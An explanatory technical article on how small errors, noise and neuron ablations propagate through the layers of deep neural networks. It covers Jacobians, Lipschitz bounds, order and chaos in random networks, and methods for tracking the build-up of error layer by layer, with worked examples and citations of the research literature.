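# How errors inside deep networks grow with depth, and what removing neurons reveals

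## What is a perturbation inside a network, and what does it mean to ablate a neuron?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of processing stages called layers. A deep network has many layers, and in the simplest designs each one works only on what the layer before it produced. An error that enters at one layer therefore passes to the layers after it, and may grow, shrink, or vanish on the way to the output.

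A perturbation is any change to a value inside a network. Engineers study perturbations to learn how much inaccuracy a network can tolerate on cheap or noisy hardware. Other researchers introduce them on purpose to study how a trained network works. The crudest kind is ablation, in which the experimenter switches off part of the network, often a single neuron, and looks at what happens to the predictions.

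### Layers, neurons and logits

The fully connected network is a chain of layers that all have the same form:

hₗ = φ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the vector (list of numbers) that arrives from the previous layer, and h₀ is the input itself. Layer l multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights Wₗ, adds a vector of biases bₗ, and applies the activation function φ to each number in the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

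Each number in hₗ is the output of one neuron, or unit, and its value for a given input is that neuron's activation. A common choice for φ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small filters across the whole picture. In such a network, "a neuron" usually means one channel, the full map of responses that one filter produces.

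The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Early layers are near the input and late layers near the output, though some papers call them "lower" and "upper". After the last hidden layer, one more matrix multiplication produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, so an error changes the label only if it changes which class scores highest. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) examines networks that recognise handwritten digits, taking in 784 pixel values and producing ten scores.

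### The Jacobian of a layer

The effect of a layer on a small error depends on the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output neuron i changes when incoming activation j changes. For a layer of the form above, the Jacobian is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of φ at that neuron (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*). If a neuron is on a flat stretch of φ, such as a sigmoid close to 0 or 1, the entries in its row are close to zero, and small errors hardly get through it.

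For example, a layer of two ReLU neurons might receive the activations (1, 2). The first neuron computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second computes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Both results are positive, so the ReLU does not change them and its slope is 1. The Jacobian is therefore the weight matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1).

If the first incoming activation now rises by 0.1, the outputs rise by 0.2 and 0.1, a change of length 0.22 (the square root of the sum of squares). The error has grown by a factor of 2.2, which is the layer's gain in that direction. If the second incoming activation rises by 0.1 instead, the outputs change by −0.1 and +0.1, and the gain is only 1.4. Over all directions, the gain of this small layer ranges from 1.3 to 2.3, so a single figure for a layer's gain is always an average or a worst case. In a deep network, many such gains compound.

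### Kinds of perturbation

Absolute noise has the same typical size regardless of the activation. Maksimov and colleagues, who call it additive, add √(2D)·ξ to each neuron's output, where ξ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and D sets the intensity. Relative noise scales with the signal. In their multiplicative version, they multiply each activation by 1 + √(2D)·ξ, so a neuron at zero receives no noise. Other experimenters scale the noise to the typical size of a whole layer's activations, so even a neuron at zero receives some.

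The type of noise and where it enters the network both matter when comparing results. In a network with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid neurons and a clean accuracy of about 94%, Maksimov and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 31.6% under additive noise with D = 1, but only to 47.8% under multiplicative noise with the same D. This is partly because a sigmoid activation never exceeds 1, so noise proportional to it is always smaller than additive noise of equal D. They also found that noise added before the activation function did much less harm than noise added after it, since the sigmoid has a slope of at most one quarter and flattens out at both ends.

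Weights can also be noisy. If a weight is off by δ, the receiving neuron's sum is off by δ times the sending neuron's activation, so the error in the sum varies from input to input even though the weight error stays the same. Maksimov and colleagues instead drew new noise for every image.

Rounding error comes from quantization, which means storing weights or activations with fewer bits. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.25, 0.61 is rounded to 0.5, an error of −0.11. No value within the permitted range is off by more than 0.125. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the same input produces the same errors each time.

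An adversarial perturbation is chosen to do the most harm for its size. In the two-neuron layer above, a random error grows by a factor of about 1.9 (root mean square over all directions), whereas an adversary who knows the Jacobian can pick the direction in which it grows by 2.3. The adversary usually controls only the input, but the change reaches the first hidden layer as a perturbation like any other.

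### Ablation is a large step along one coordinate

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value, in the simplest case zero. This perturbs only one coordinate of hₗ, and when the fixed value is zero, the perturbation is as large as the activation itself. If the activation is already zero for a given input, as it often is for ReLU neurons, setting it to zero changes nothing. Otherwise the relative error is −100%, which can easily be too large a change for the Jacobian to describe its effect.

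In the two-neuron layer, ablating the first incoming neuron moves its activation from 1 to 0. The Jacobian predicts changes of −2 and −1 in the outputs, which would take them from (0.5, 2) to (−1.5, 1). But a ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero, so the true outputs are (0, 1). The first output falls by 0.5, a quarter of the predicted amount.

The gap between the slope and the full step appears in *Skeletonization*, one of the earliest papers on the subject. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this for every unit is slow because each one requires a full pass through the training set. So they imagined a gate on each unit's output, fully open at 1 and shut at 0, took the derivative of the error with the gate open, and assumed that the same slope held all the way down to 0. In a toy problem where one of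 four inputs was enough for a perfect answer, both measures picked out that input, but its exact relevance was 5.36 and the estimate was 0.46.

Hu and colleagues derived how much a small perturbation at each neuron should affect the output, then checked the result by fixing randomly chosen neurons at 0 and counting changed predictions. Their derivation relies on the Jacobian, so it requires the errors to be small. Fixing a neuron at 0 can change its value by a large amount, so agreement between the derivation and the ablation results supports the theory but doesn't quite test it.

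Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons for judging a unit's importance by removing it rather than by looking at the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of large weights may cancel each other. The receiving units may be close to saturation, the flat part of the sigmoid, where even a large input makes little difference, or they may have only weak connections onward. And a unit whose activity hardly varies could be replaced by a constant bias.

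Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero. This works in their small digit network because it has ReLU units and no biases. A neuron that kept its bias would still output a constant, and a sigmoid neuron with no input has an activation of 0.5. Zero is also not always the best replacement value. For networks that control robot arms, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, recommend replacing the memory state with its average value, because zero may be far from anything the later layers normally receive.

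### Scoring the damage

Suppose the two-neuron layer feeds an output layer with two classes. The logit for class A is the first activation plus three times the second, and the logit for class B is twice the first plus the second. The intact network produces logits of 6.5 for A and 3 for B. After the ablation they are 3 and 1. Both drop by more than half, but the network still predicts A, with its probability reduced from 97% to 88%.

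| Damage score | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | Length of the difference between clean and perturbed activations at a layer, often divided by the clean length | 1.12, or 54% of the clean length |
| Change in logits | Length of the difference between the two sets of logits | 4.03 |
| Divergence between output distributions | Usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, under the clean probabilities, of the logarithm of clean over perturbed probability | 0.053 |
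| Label flip rate | Share of inputs whose predicted class changes | 0 |
| Loss of accuracy | Fall in the share of inputs with a correct label | 0 |

The label flip rate depends on how close the inputs lie to a decision boundary as well as on the size of the damage. For an input with logits of 3.1 and 3.0, a shift of 0.2 in one of them can be enough to flip the label. The change in logits can also mislead, because a perturbation that adds the same amount to every logit may produce a large distance without changing the probabilities. In practice the scores often agree. For example, Dai and colleagues covered patches of the camera image that a simulated robot arm received and measured the distance between the logits with and without the patch. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gave qualitatively similar maps of which patches mattered.

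Accuracy is the score users care about, but it is the coarsest of the five. A prediction that changes from one wrong class to another counts as a flip but leaves accuracy unchanged, and one that changes from wrong to right offsets a loss elsewhere in the net figure. Meyes and colleagues found many wrong-to-right changes. Removing one unit from the first hidden layer of their digit network lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points, while accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7%. Across the 20 units of that layer, the overall loss ranged from just over one point to 44.5 points.

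### Where the errors, and the method, come from

The most familiar source of internal error is low-precision arithmetic, which saves memory and time by using fewer bits per number. Faulty hardware can also flip a bit in memory, which may change a weight imperceptibly or, if the bit is in the number's exponent, by many orders of magnitude. In analog hardware, the neurons and connections are inherently noisy physical devices, such as lasers and memristors (resistors whose resistance depends on past current). Maksimov and colleagues based their noise model on an optical experiment with such hardware. Errors can also come from inputs that someone has deliberately manipulated to make the error grow.

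Ablation comes from the study of brains. In the 1820s, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to learn what each part did. According to the history *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, he concluded that the cerebral hemispheres work as a whole and that, if not too much is removed, the rest can recover the lost functions in time. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) found something very similar in NETtalk, an early artificial network that converts spelling into speech sounds. As they damaged its connections, its performance declined very slowly. No single connection or unit was essential, and retraining after damage was much faster than the original training.

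Sietsma and Dow (1988), in *Neural Net Pruning*, removed whole units for a practical reason. Nobody could say in advance how large a network a problem required, so they trained one that was too large and then pruned units that had a constant output or duplicated others. The smaller network performed as well as the original or better. Ablation is the same operation as pruning, but the experimenter hopes to find units that make a difference rather than units that don't.

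In an artificial network, an experimenter can remove any neuron, record how every other neuron responds, and then put it back. But silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain remains technically difficult, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*.

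## When does a small error grow as it passes through the layers?

The two-neuron layer in the example above had a gain between 1.3 and 2.3, depending on the error's direction. Over many layers, even gains slightly above or below 1 can compound into a large effect.

### A product over the remaining layers

Suppose that an error δₗ enters at layer l, so that the next layer receives hₗ + δₗ instead of hₗ. If the error is small, layer l + 1 turns it into Jₗ₊₁δₗ, the layer's Jacobian times the error. Layer l + 2 multiplies this by its own Jacobian, and so on up to the last layer, L:

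δ_L ≈ J_L ⋯ Jₗ₊₂ Jₗ₊₁ δₗ

Each layer after the point where an error enters multiplies the error by that layer's gain. If the n remaining layers all have the same gain g, the error is multiplied by gⁿ. In a 20-layer network, an error in the input ends up about 38 times as large with a gain of 1.2, and shrinks to 12% of its original size with a gain of 0.9. An error that enters with only five layers left grows to about 2.5 times its original size with a gain of 1.2, and shrinks to 59% with a gain of 0.9.

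If the gain is above 1, an error near the input therefore does more harm than an equal one just before the output, because it grows more. If the gain is below 1, the earlier error fades more and does less harm.

A small error is more likely to change the prediction when it grows faster than the clean activations. If each layer multiplies both by 1.2, the error stays the same fraction of the activations. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights of one layer doubles an input error's effect on the output, but it also doubles every logit, so no predicted label changes.

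### The worst case and the average

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio, over all inputs and directions, between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Computing it exactly is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, so researchers usually settle for an upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of every layer's largest singular value, which is the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this bound for networks of linear or convolutional layers whose activation function is never steeper than 1, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh.

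The bound always holds, but it is usually far too high. An error reaches it only by entering each layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound is 4, yet together they leave every vector unchanged.

The product also ignores the flat parts of the activation function. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says the bound can be too conservative mainly because it doesn't use the fact that the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute x itself, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The gain is exactly 1, because only one of the two neurons is on at a time. But the weights into the pair and the weights out of it each have a largest singular value of √2, so the bound is 2. A chain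 of 20 such pairs still outputs x, but its bound is over a million.

Measurements on trained networks show the same gap. For one network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a product bound of 998, a tighter bound of 407, and a largest measured value of 28. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with the largest gain at any training image they sampled. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

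A search over training images could miss a much worse input. To test this, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the highest gains in a smaller classifier, blended them into a million new inputs, and found that the gains rose by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two input dimensions, they could search almost the whole input space. The maximum gain over a million points was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389.

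These measured gains are still for the worst direction at each input. An error with no preferred direction, which roughly describes rounding errors, grows by the root mean square of the Jacobian's singular values. Over a stack of layers, these averages multiply only if each layer's weights are independent of the error's incoming direction. In a stack of 20 copies of the layer that doubles one coordinate and halves the other, almost any error soon lies along the doubled coordinate, and its growth comes close to the worst case of 2²⁰. It is hard to know in advance how the layers of a trained network align, but one can calculate the growth for random weights.

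### Order and chaos in wide random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) did this calculation for very wide, untrained networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They drew each weight and bias from a bell curve with mean 0. The variance was σ_w²/N for weights, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer, and σ_b² for biases. Dividing by N keeps the sum a neuron receives about the same size however wide the layers are.

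Consider a small error u in the sums s that the neurons of one layer receive. Neuron j passes on φ′(sⱼ)uⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and neuron i of the next layer adds up these contributions with its random weights Wᵢⱼ. Now square this total and average over the weights. All the cross terms vanish, because the weights are independent with mean zero, and σ_w²/N times the sum of φ′(sⱼ)²uⱼ² remains. If the next layer also has N neurons, adding them up cancels the 1/N. On average, then, one layer multiplies the squared length of the error by

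χ = σ_w² E[φ′(s)²]

where E stands for the average over neurons. The typical layer gain is √χ.

If χ is below 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. The activations produced by any two inputs become more similar with each layer, so perturbations fade, and so does the information about which input the network received. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs produce increasingly different activations as depth increases.

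A tanh network with no biases and σ_w below 1 shrinks its activations towards zero, where tanh has a slope of 1, so χ equals σ_w². Setting σ_w = 0.9 gives the gain of 0.9 from the first example. Larger weights increase χ more slowly than σ_w², because they also push neurons onto the flat parts of tanh. Biases move the network towards order because they are the same for every input, which makes different inputs look more alike. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, the length of the signal settled within about four layers, as the theory predicted, while the similarity between two inputs took about 20 layers to settle.

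*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derives a depth scale, ξ, from χ. In the ordered phase, the correlation between two inputs approaches 1, and the remaining gap shrinks like e^(−l/ξ) with depth l, where ξ = −1/ln χ. This scale is 4.7 layers for χ = 0.81 (a gain of 0.9) and about 49 for χ = 0.98, and it becomes infinite at the boundary with the chaotic phase. χ also controls the gradients, the signals that training sends backwards through the network. In random networks of 240 layers, the gradients vanished exponentially in the ordered phase and exploded in the chaotic one.

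Schoenholz and colleagues then tried to train fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images. Training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, which is about 28 layers at χ = 0.81. A very deep plain network can therefore learn only if its initial weights put it close to χ = 1, where errors neither explode nor die out.

Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero in every layer. Two copies of the same input lose different neurons, so each layer adds a new difference and the copies no longer become identical at any depth. Zeroing as few as 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

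The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide layers, but *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats it as a good starting point for networks of practical width. This is consistent with the simulations by Poole and colleagues.

### The gain of a ReLU layer

For ReLU the average is easy to work out. A neuron has a slope of 1 if its sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. With random weights and biases that are symmetric around zero, both cases are equally likely, so half of the neurons are on and E[φ′²] is 1/2. This gives

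χ = σ_w²/2

and a layer gain of σ_w/√2. The gain is 1 when σ_w² = 2, meaning that each weight has a variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming connections. This choice, known as He initialisation after Kaiming He, is the standard one for ReLU networks. The gains of 1.2 and 0.9 in the first example correspond to σ_w² = 2.88 and 1.62.

Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their framework because its activations have no upper limit and may never settle at a fixed size. The formula for the gain still applies, since the slope of a ReLU neuron depends only on the sign of its sum, but the lack of a fixed size changes what the gain means. Without biases, a random ReLU layer multiplies the squared lengths of both the error and the clean signal by σ_w²/2 on average, so large weights make both explode together. In a tanh network the signal settles at a fixed length, so any further growth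 of the error is relative to the signal.

### Does a curve of inputs get longer with depth?

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with a gain of 1. They imagined feeding a random network a curve of inputs, such as an arc from one image to another, and measuring the curve's length after each layer. Each tiny step along the curve is a small perturbation of the point before it, so the curve gets longer if small errors along it grow.

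Their theorem concerns networks with k neurons per layer and curves that do not run straight out from the origin. For ReLU networks, it puts the expected length after d layers at no less than the order of

(σ_w √k / √(k + 1))ᵈ

times the original length. In wide networks this is close to σ_wᵈ. For hard tanh, a version of tanh made of straight pieces, the corresponding base in wide networks without biases is √σ_w, so the bound grows more slowly with the weights.

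The argument can start from any layer, so Raghu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation grows exponentially with the remaining depth, the number of layers after the one where it enters. Errors in early weights should then do more damage than errors in late ones, and their noise experiment on a trained image classifier supported this.

At σ_w² = 2, the ReLU theorem as printed implies that a curve's length grows about a thousandfold over 20 wide layers. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that the length doesn't grow on average if the network has as many inputs as outputs. The paper traces part of the conflict to a misprint in the earlier proof, whose last step had lost a factor of 2. The team behind that proof confirmed the error. The correct base for wide networks is σ_w/2, not σ_w.

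In the appendix proof by Raghu and colleagues, the 2 is the product of two factors of √2. One reflects a real effect, since half of the neurons are off. The other comes from a simplification that makes the bound lower than it needs to be. The table compares the actual growth with the two versions of the bound, for wide layers and with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1.

| σ_w² | Layer gain, σ_w/√2 | Actual growth over 20 layers (root mean square) | Lower bound as Raghu and colleagues printed it | Lower bound with the 2 restored |
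|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 125 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 2.88 | 1.2 | 38 | 39,000 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The printed lower bound is above the true value in every row, so it cannot be valid. The corrected bound is valid but proves growth only for σ_w² above 4, although errors also grow between 2 and 4.

For networks with He initialisation, Hanin and colleagues calculated the average directly. They found that the expected length after passing through the network is close to

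√(n_out/n_in) · exp(−⅝ Σ 1/nₗ)

times the original length, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs and the sum runs over the widths nₗ of the hidden layers. With equally many inputs and outputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the curve keeps about 88% of its length. With 20 neurons per layer it keeps about 54%. In their simulations, the average over 500 random networks closely followed the formula.

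The slight shrinkage comes from chance differences between layers. The number of active neurons and the size of their weights vary from layer to layer, so some layers stretch an error more than others. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the error's average squared length stays exactly the same, but its average length shrinks because the average of varying square roots is always below the square root of the average. The calculation also assumes that each layer's random weights are independent of the other layers' weights. The directions that one layer stretches therefore have no tendency to match those that the next layer stretches, and the worst-case alignment almost never happens.

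The remaining disagreement is mostly about weight scale. Hanin and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its output, and therefore the length of the curve, by cᴸ (exactly, if there are no biases). The length must then grow exponentially with depth if c is above 1 and shrink exponentially if c is below 1. They regard the larger weights in the earlier work as unrealistic. This criticism is fair at the start of training, and the experiments by Raghu and colleagues support it, since their convolutional network with σ_w² = 2 showed no exponential growth before training.

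Training increased the variance of the weights in every layer of the same network, and the length of the curve then grew exponentially with depth, except for drops at the pooling layers and the final layer. Hanin and colleagues note that their theorem may not hold after training. Khromov and Singh also found that sensitivity rose during training. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons per layer, the largest gain at any training example increased 63-fold, and even with 65,536 neurons per layer it increased 40-fold. But this is the gain of the whole network in its most sensitive direction, so it doesn't show whether the growth is spread evenly over the layers.

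We should expect some increase, because a classifier has to give very different outputs to inputs on either side of a decision boundary. In the toy problem by Khromov and Singh, the gain was highest near those boundaries. A random network has no such reason to stretch some directions more than others, so I would trust the theorem of Hanin and colleagues to describe a network before training and rely on measurements once training begins.

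Even before training, a network with an average gain of 1 can amplify errors in some directions. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, studied random ReLU networks with d inputs and a single output. Their weights are scaled so that a change in a fixed direction has an average squared gain of 1. The squared slope in the steepest direction equals the sum of the squared slopes in d perpendicular directions, so it averages d, and the steepest gain is typically about √d. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 28. They proved that the Lipschitz constant, the largest gain over all inputs and directions, is very likely at least √d/4 if the layers are wide enough. Their upper bound contains the factor (3√2)ᴸ, about 4.2 for every hidden layer, which leaves open how fast the Lipschitz constant grows with depth.

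### Where the small-error rule breaks down

If the neurons saturate, the distance between two activation vectors is limited, even though the product of Jacobians can grow indefinitely. Two vectors of length r at an angle with cosine c are r√(2(1 − c)) apart. Poole and colleagues found that in the chaotic phase c settles at a value below 1, which falls to 0 for very large weights. The error therefore levels off at no more than √2 times the length of the signal. At a gain of 1.2 per layer, an error of 1% would pass this limit after 28 layers, so its growth must slow before then. In a deep enough network, large and small early errors end up doing the same damage.

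In ReLU networks, the rule is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off, because the network is then a linear function of its input and small errors add and scale as the Jacobians predict. Once a neuron switches, the prediction can be too large or too small. In the ablation example above, it was too large because the neuron switched off partway. For an example where it is too small, suppose a neuron's sum is −0.05 and the error adds 0.2. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.15, but the rule predicts no change because the slope was 0 before the error was added.

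Very large errors in a random ReLU layer grow less than small ones. Suppose an error at the input turns a vector x of length 1 into −x, in a network with He initialisation and no biases. The squared distance between the two inputs is 4. Every first-layer neuron that is on for x is off for −x, so the two outputs share no active neurons. If the layer is as wide as the input, each output has an average squared length of 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 on average. The gain is then √(2/4), or 0.71, compared with 1 for a small error.

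Pooling layers, which many convolutional networks use to shrink their images, reduce errors in another way. Average pooling replaces, say, four neighbouring values with their mean. If the four errors are independent, the error in the mean is half as large as each of them, while a signal that is the same in all four places keeps its value. If the errors are identical, averaging doesn't reduce them. Max pooling keeps only the largest of the four values. With activations of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, an error that raises the second value by less than 0.5 disappears, while any small error in the first passes through unchanged.

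## How is the build-up of error measured layer by layer?

The product of layer gains describes how a single error changes after entering at one layer. In a quantized network or on analog hardware, every layer adds its own error to the errors it passes on. To measure the build-up, researchers run the clean and perturbed networks on the same input and, at each layer, separate the new error from the error from earlier layers.

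### Inherited error plus new error

Hu and colleagues developed this way of tracking error to measure how complicated a function a sigmoid or tanh network computes. They replaced each neuron's smooth activation function with a chain of straight pieces and counted the pieces needed for a good fit. Each replacement creates a small error at one neuron, so they had to work out how these errors combine at the output.

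Let Fₗ be the clean layer and F̃ₗ the altered one. The clean layer receives hₗ₋₁, while the altered layer receives hₗ₋₁ + rₗ₋₁, where rₗ₋₁ is the error accumulated so far. The accumulated error after layer l is

rₗ = F̃ₗ(hₗ₋₁ + rₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Now add and subtract Fₗ(hₗ₋₁ + rₗ₋₁), the output of the clean layer for the perturbed input:

rₗ = [F̃ₗ(hₗ₋₁ + rₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(hₗ₋₁ + rₗ₋₁)] + [Fₗ(hₗ₋₁ + rₗ₋₁) − Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)]

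The first bracket compares two layers on the same input, so it contains only the new error. The second compares two inputs to the same clean layer, so it contains only the inherited error, which is about Jₗrₗ₋₁ if the error is small. Hu and colleagues then take absolute values, average over inputs, and assume that the inherited error is independent of the clean activations. This gives

E|rₗ| ≤ E[eₗ] + E|Jₗ| · E|rₗ₋₁| + remainder

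where eₗ is the size of the new error at each neuron and |Jₗ| is the Jacobian with every minus sign removed. The remainder covers the curvature of the layer and the fact that a layer makes a slightly different new error when its input has drifted. At the first hidden layer there is nothing to inherit, so the accumulated error is just the new error.

A chain of three layers with one neuron each shows how the recursion works. Suppose every layer adds a new error of 0.01, layer 2 doubles the error it receives, and layer 3 multiplies the error it receives by 1.5. The accumulated error is 0.01 after the first layer, 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.03 after the second, and 0.01 + 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.055 after the third.

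The same total is the sum of what each layer's error contributes. The first layer's error is multiplied by both gains and contributes 3 × 0.01, the second layer's contributes 1.5 × 0.01, and the third layer's contributes 0.01. Hu and colleagues call these multipliers amplification coefficients. To compute them in a wide network, they multiply the averaged absolute Jacobians of all later layers and the absolute weights of the output layer. The coefficient of neuron j is the sum of column j of this product, divided by the number of classes. The coefficients depend only on the clean network, so they stay the same whatever error is added later.

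| Layer | New error | Accumulated error, all errors adding up | Typical accumulated error, independent errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.022 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 1 |

The coefficients fall with depth because fewer layers remain to amplify a later error, while the accumulated error rises with depth because more of the earlier layers have contributed errors.

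Hu and colleagues plotted both quantities for two trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons each. One used sigmoid neurons to classify handwritten digits, and the other used tanh neurons to classify small colour photographs. They kept the layers equally wide so that width would not affect the comparison. In both networks, neurons in earlier layers had larger coefficients. They predicted that the accumulated error would instead grow exponentially towards later layers, but three layers are too few to tell exponential growth from a steady increase.

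The two trends are opposite only if the gains are above 1. If both gains in the chain were 0.5, the accumulated error would still rise, from 0.01 to 0.015 and then 0.0175, but the coefficients would also rise, from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1, so a late error would do the most harm. An accumulated error that grows with depth is therefore not evidence that early layers are more sensitive. With a constant gain g below 1, the accumulated error levels off at the new error divided by 1 − g, which is 0.02 here.

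When they built their approximation, Hu and colleagues settled for treating the errors of all neurons as equally important instead of weighting them by the coefficients, because the replacement errors were too large at that stage to ignore the remainder. They expected the remainder to grow towards the output while the coefficients shrink.

### What the absolute values overstate

Adding absolute values gives the total error when all errors push in the same direction, which is 0.055 in the chain. If the three errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their squares add instead, and the typical total is 0.01 × √(3² + 1.5² + 1²) = 0.035. If the first error has the opposite sign to the other two, the total is only 0.005.

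Errors that all have the same sign build up faster with depth than independent errors do. With a gain of 1, the errors of 100 layers add up to 100 times a single error if they all have the same sign, but typically to only 10 times if they are independent.

Signs also matter within a wide layer, unlike in a one-neuron chain, because each neuron adds up errors from all the neurons in the previous layer, with positive and negative weights that largely offset each other. Consider a layer of N neurons with the random weights of the previous section, whose variance is σ_w²/N. If all incoming errors have the same size, the typical error in a neuron's sum is σ_w times that size. Adding absolute values instead gives σ_w√(2N/π) times that size. For 300 neurons, this overestimates the error by a factor of 13.8 at every layer.

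In a sigmoid layer of 300 neurons with random weights and σ_w = 1, a typical error shrinks to a quarter of its size or less, because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds one quarter. But the absolute Jacobian can multiply the error by up to 3.5. The plotted coefficients could therefore fall with depth even in a network where errors shrink. Trained weights are neither random nor necessarily this small, so errors may well have grown in the networks of Hu and colleagues, but we can't tell from the coefficients alone. Their ablation test avoids this problem because it counts changed predictions directly.

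Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, give another worst-case version by extending the previous section's product bound to errors made at every layer. For each layer where an error enters, they multiply the norms of all the weight matrices the error passes through, then add up these products. If the norm is the largest singular value, a wide square layer of random weights contributes a factor of about 2σ_w, far less than the 13.8σ_w obtained from the weights' absolute values at 300 neurons.

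Maheshwari and colleagues measured how much networks amplify errors in practice by perturbing 16,500 photographs just enough to change the labels that two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, gave them. The relative error just before the softmax was on average about 100 times the relative error in the image for AlexNet and 117 times for VGG-19, with maximums of 651 and 825. An attack algorithm chose the perturbations, which were added only to the input, so the results are weak evidence about rounding errors made throughout the network.

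### Adding variances

For random errors, it is more accurate to track variances, the averages of the squared errors. If the new errors are independent of the inherited ones and average to zero, then

variance after layer l = new variance + (layer gain)² × inherited variance

In the chain, the variance, in units of 0.0001, is 1 after the first layer, 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 after the second, and 1 + 2.25 × 5 = 12.25 after the third. The typical error after the third layer is the square root of 12.25 × 0.0001, which is 0.035.

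Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, applies this to whole networks. Each weight matrix, and each set of activations that enters a matrix multiplication, receives independent noise proportional to its typical size. For small noise, the squared amplification of the network is the sum of one term per site:

G² = Σ qᵢ, with qᵢ = (typical size of site i)² × E‖Jᵢ‖² / E‖z‖²

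Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian from site i to the logits z, and ‖Jᵢ‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Jᵢ covers the whole path to the logits and keeps the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Each qᵢ corresponds to a squared amplification coefficient, but is not inflated by taking absolute values.

Tracking error layer by layer is also useful for analog hardware. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) begins with a simplified network in which every neuron takes the plain average of the previous layer. Some of the noise is independent for each neuron, and some is shared by a whole layer. Averaging over 200 neurons reduces the variance of the independent noise by a factor of 200 but doesn't reduce the shared noise.

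If each layer adds little new noise, only the inherited part matters, and the variance Sₙ in the sums at layer n follows

Sₙ = (slope of the activation function)² × Sₙ₋₁

The variance therefore cannot grow if the slope is at most 1 everywhere. Semenova and colleagues tested this with a sigmoid of adjustable steepness in simulated networks of up to 12 layers. When the steepest slope was 1, the variance stayed essentially the same from layer to layer. When it was 1.5, the variance grew quickly at first, then more slowly toward a limit. With steeper functions, the limit was higher and the variance reached it in fewer layers. The formula, which assumes small noise, became less accurate as the variance grew.

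The noise levels off as layers are added, although Semenova and colleagues had expected it to keep increasing. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed one quarter. A ReLU meets their condition for averaging networks because its slope never exceeds 1, but its output has no upper bound, so this limit on variance doesn't apply.

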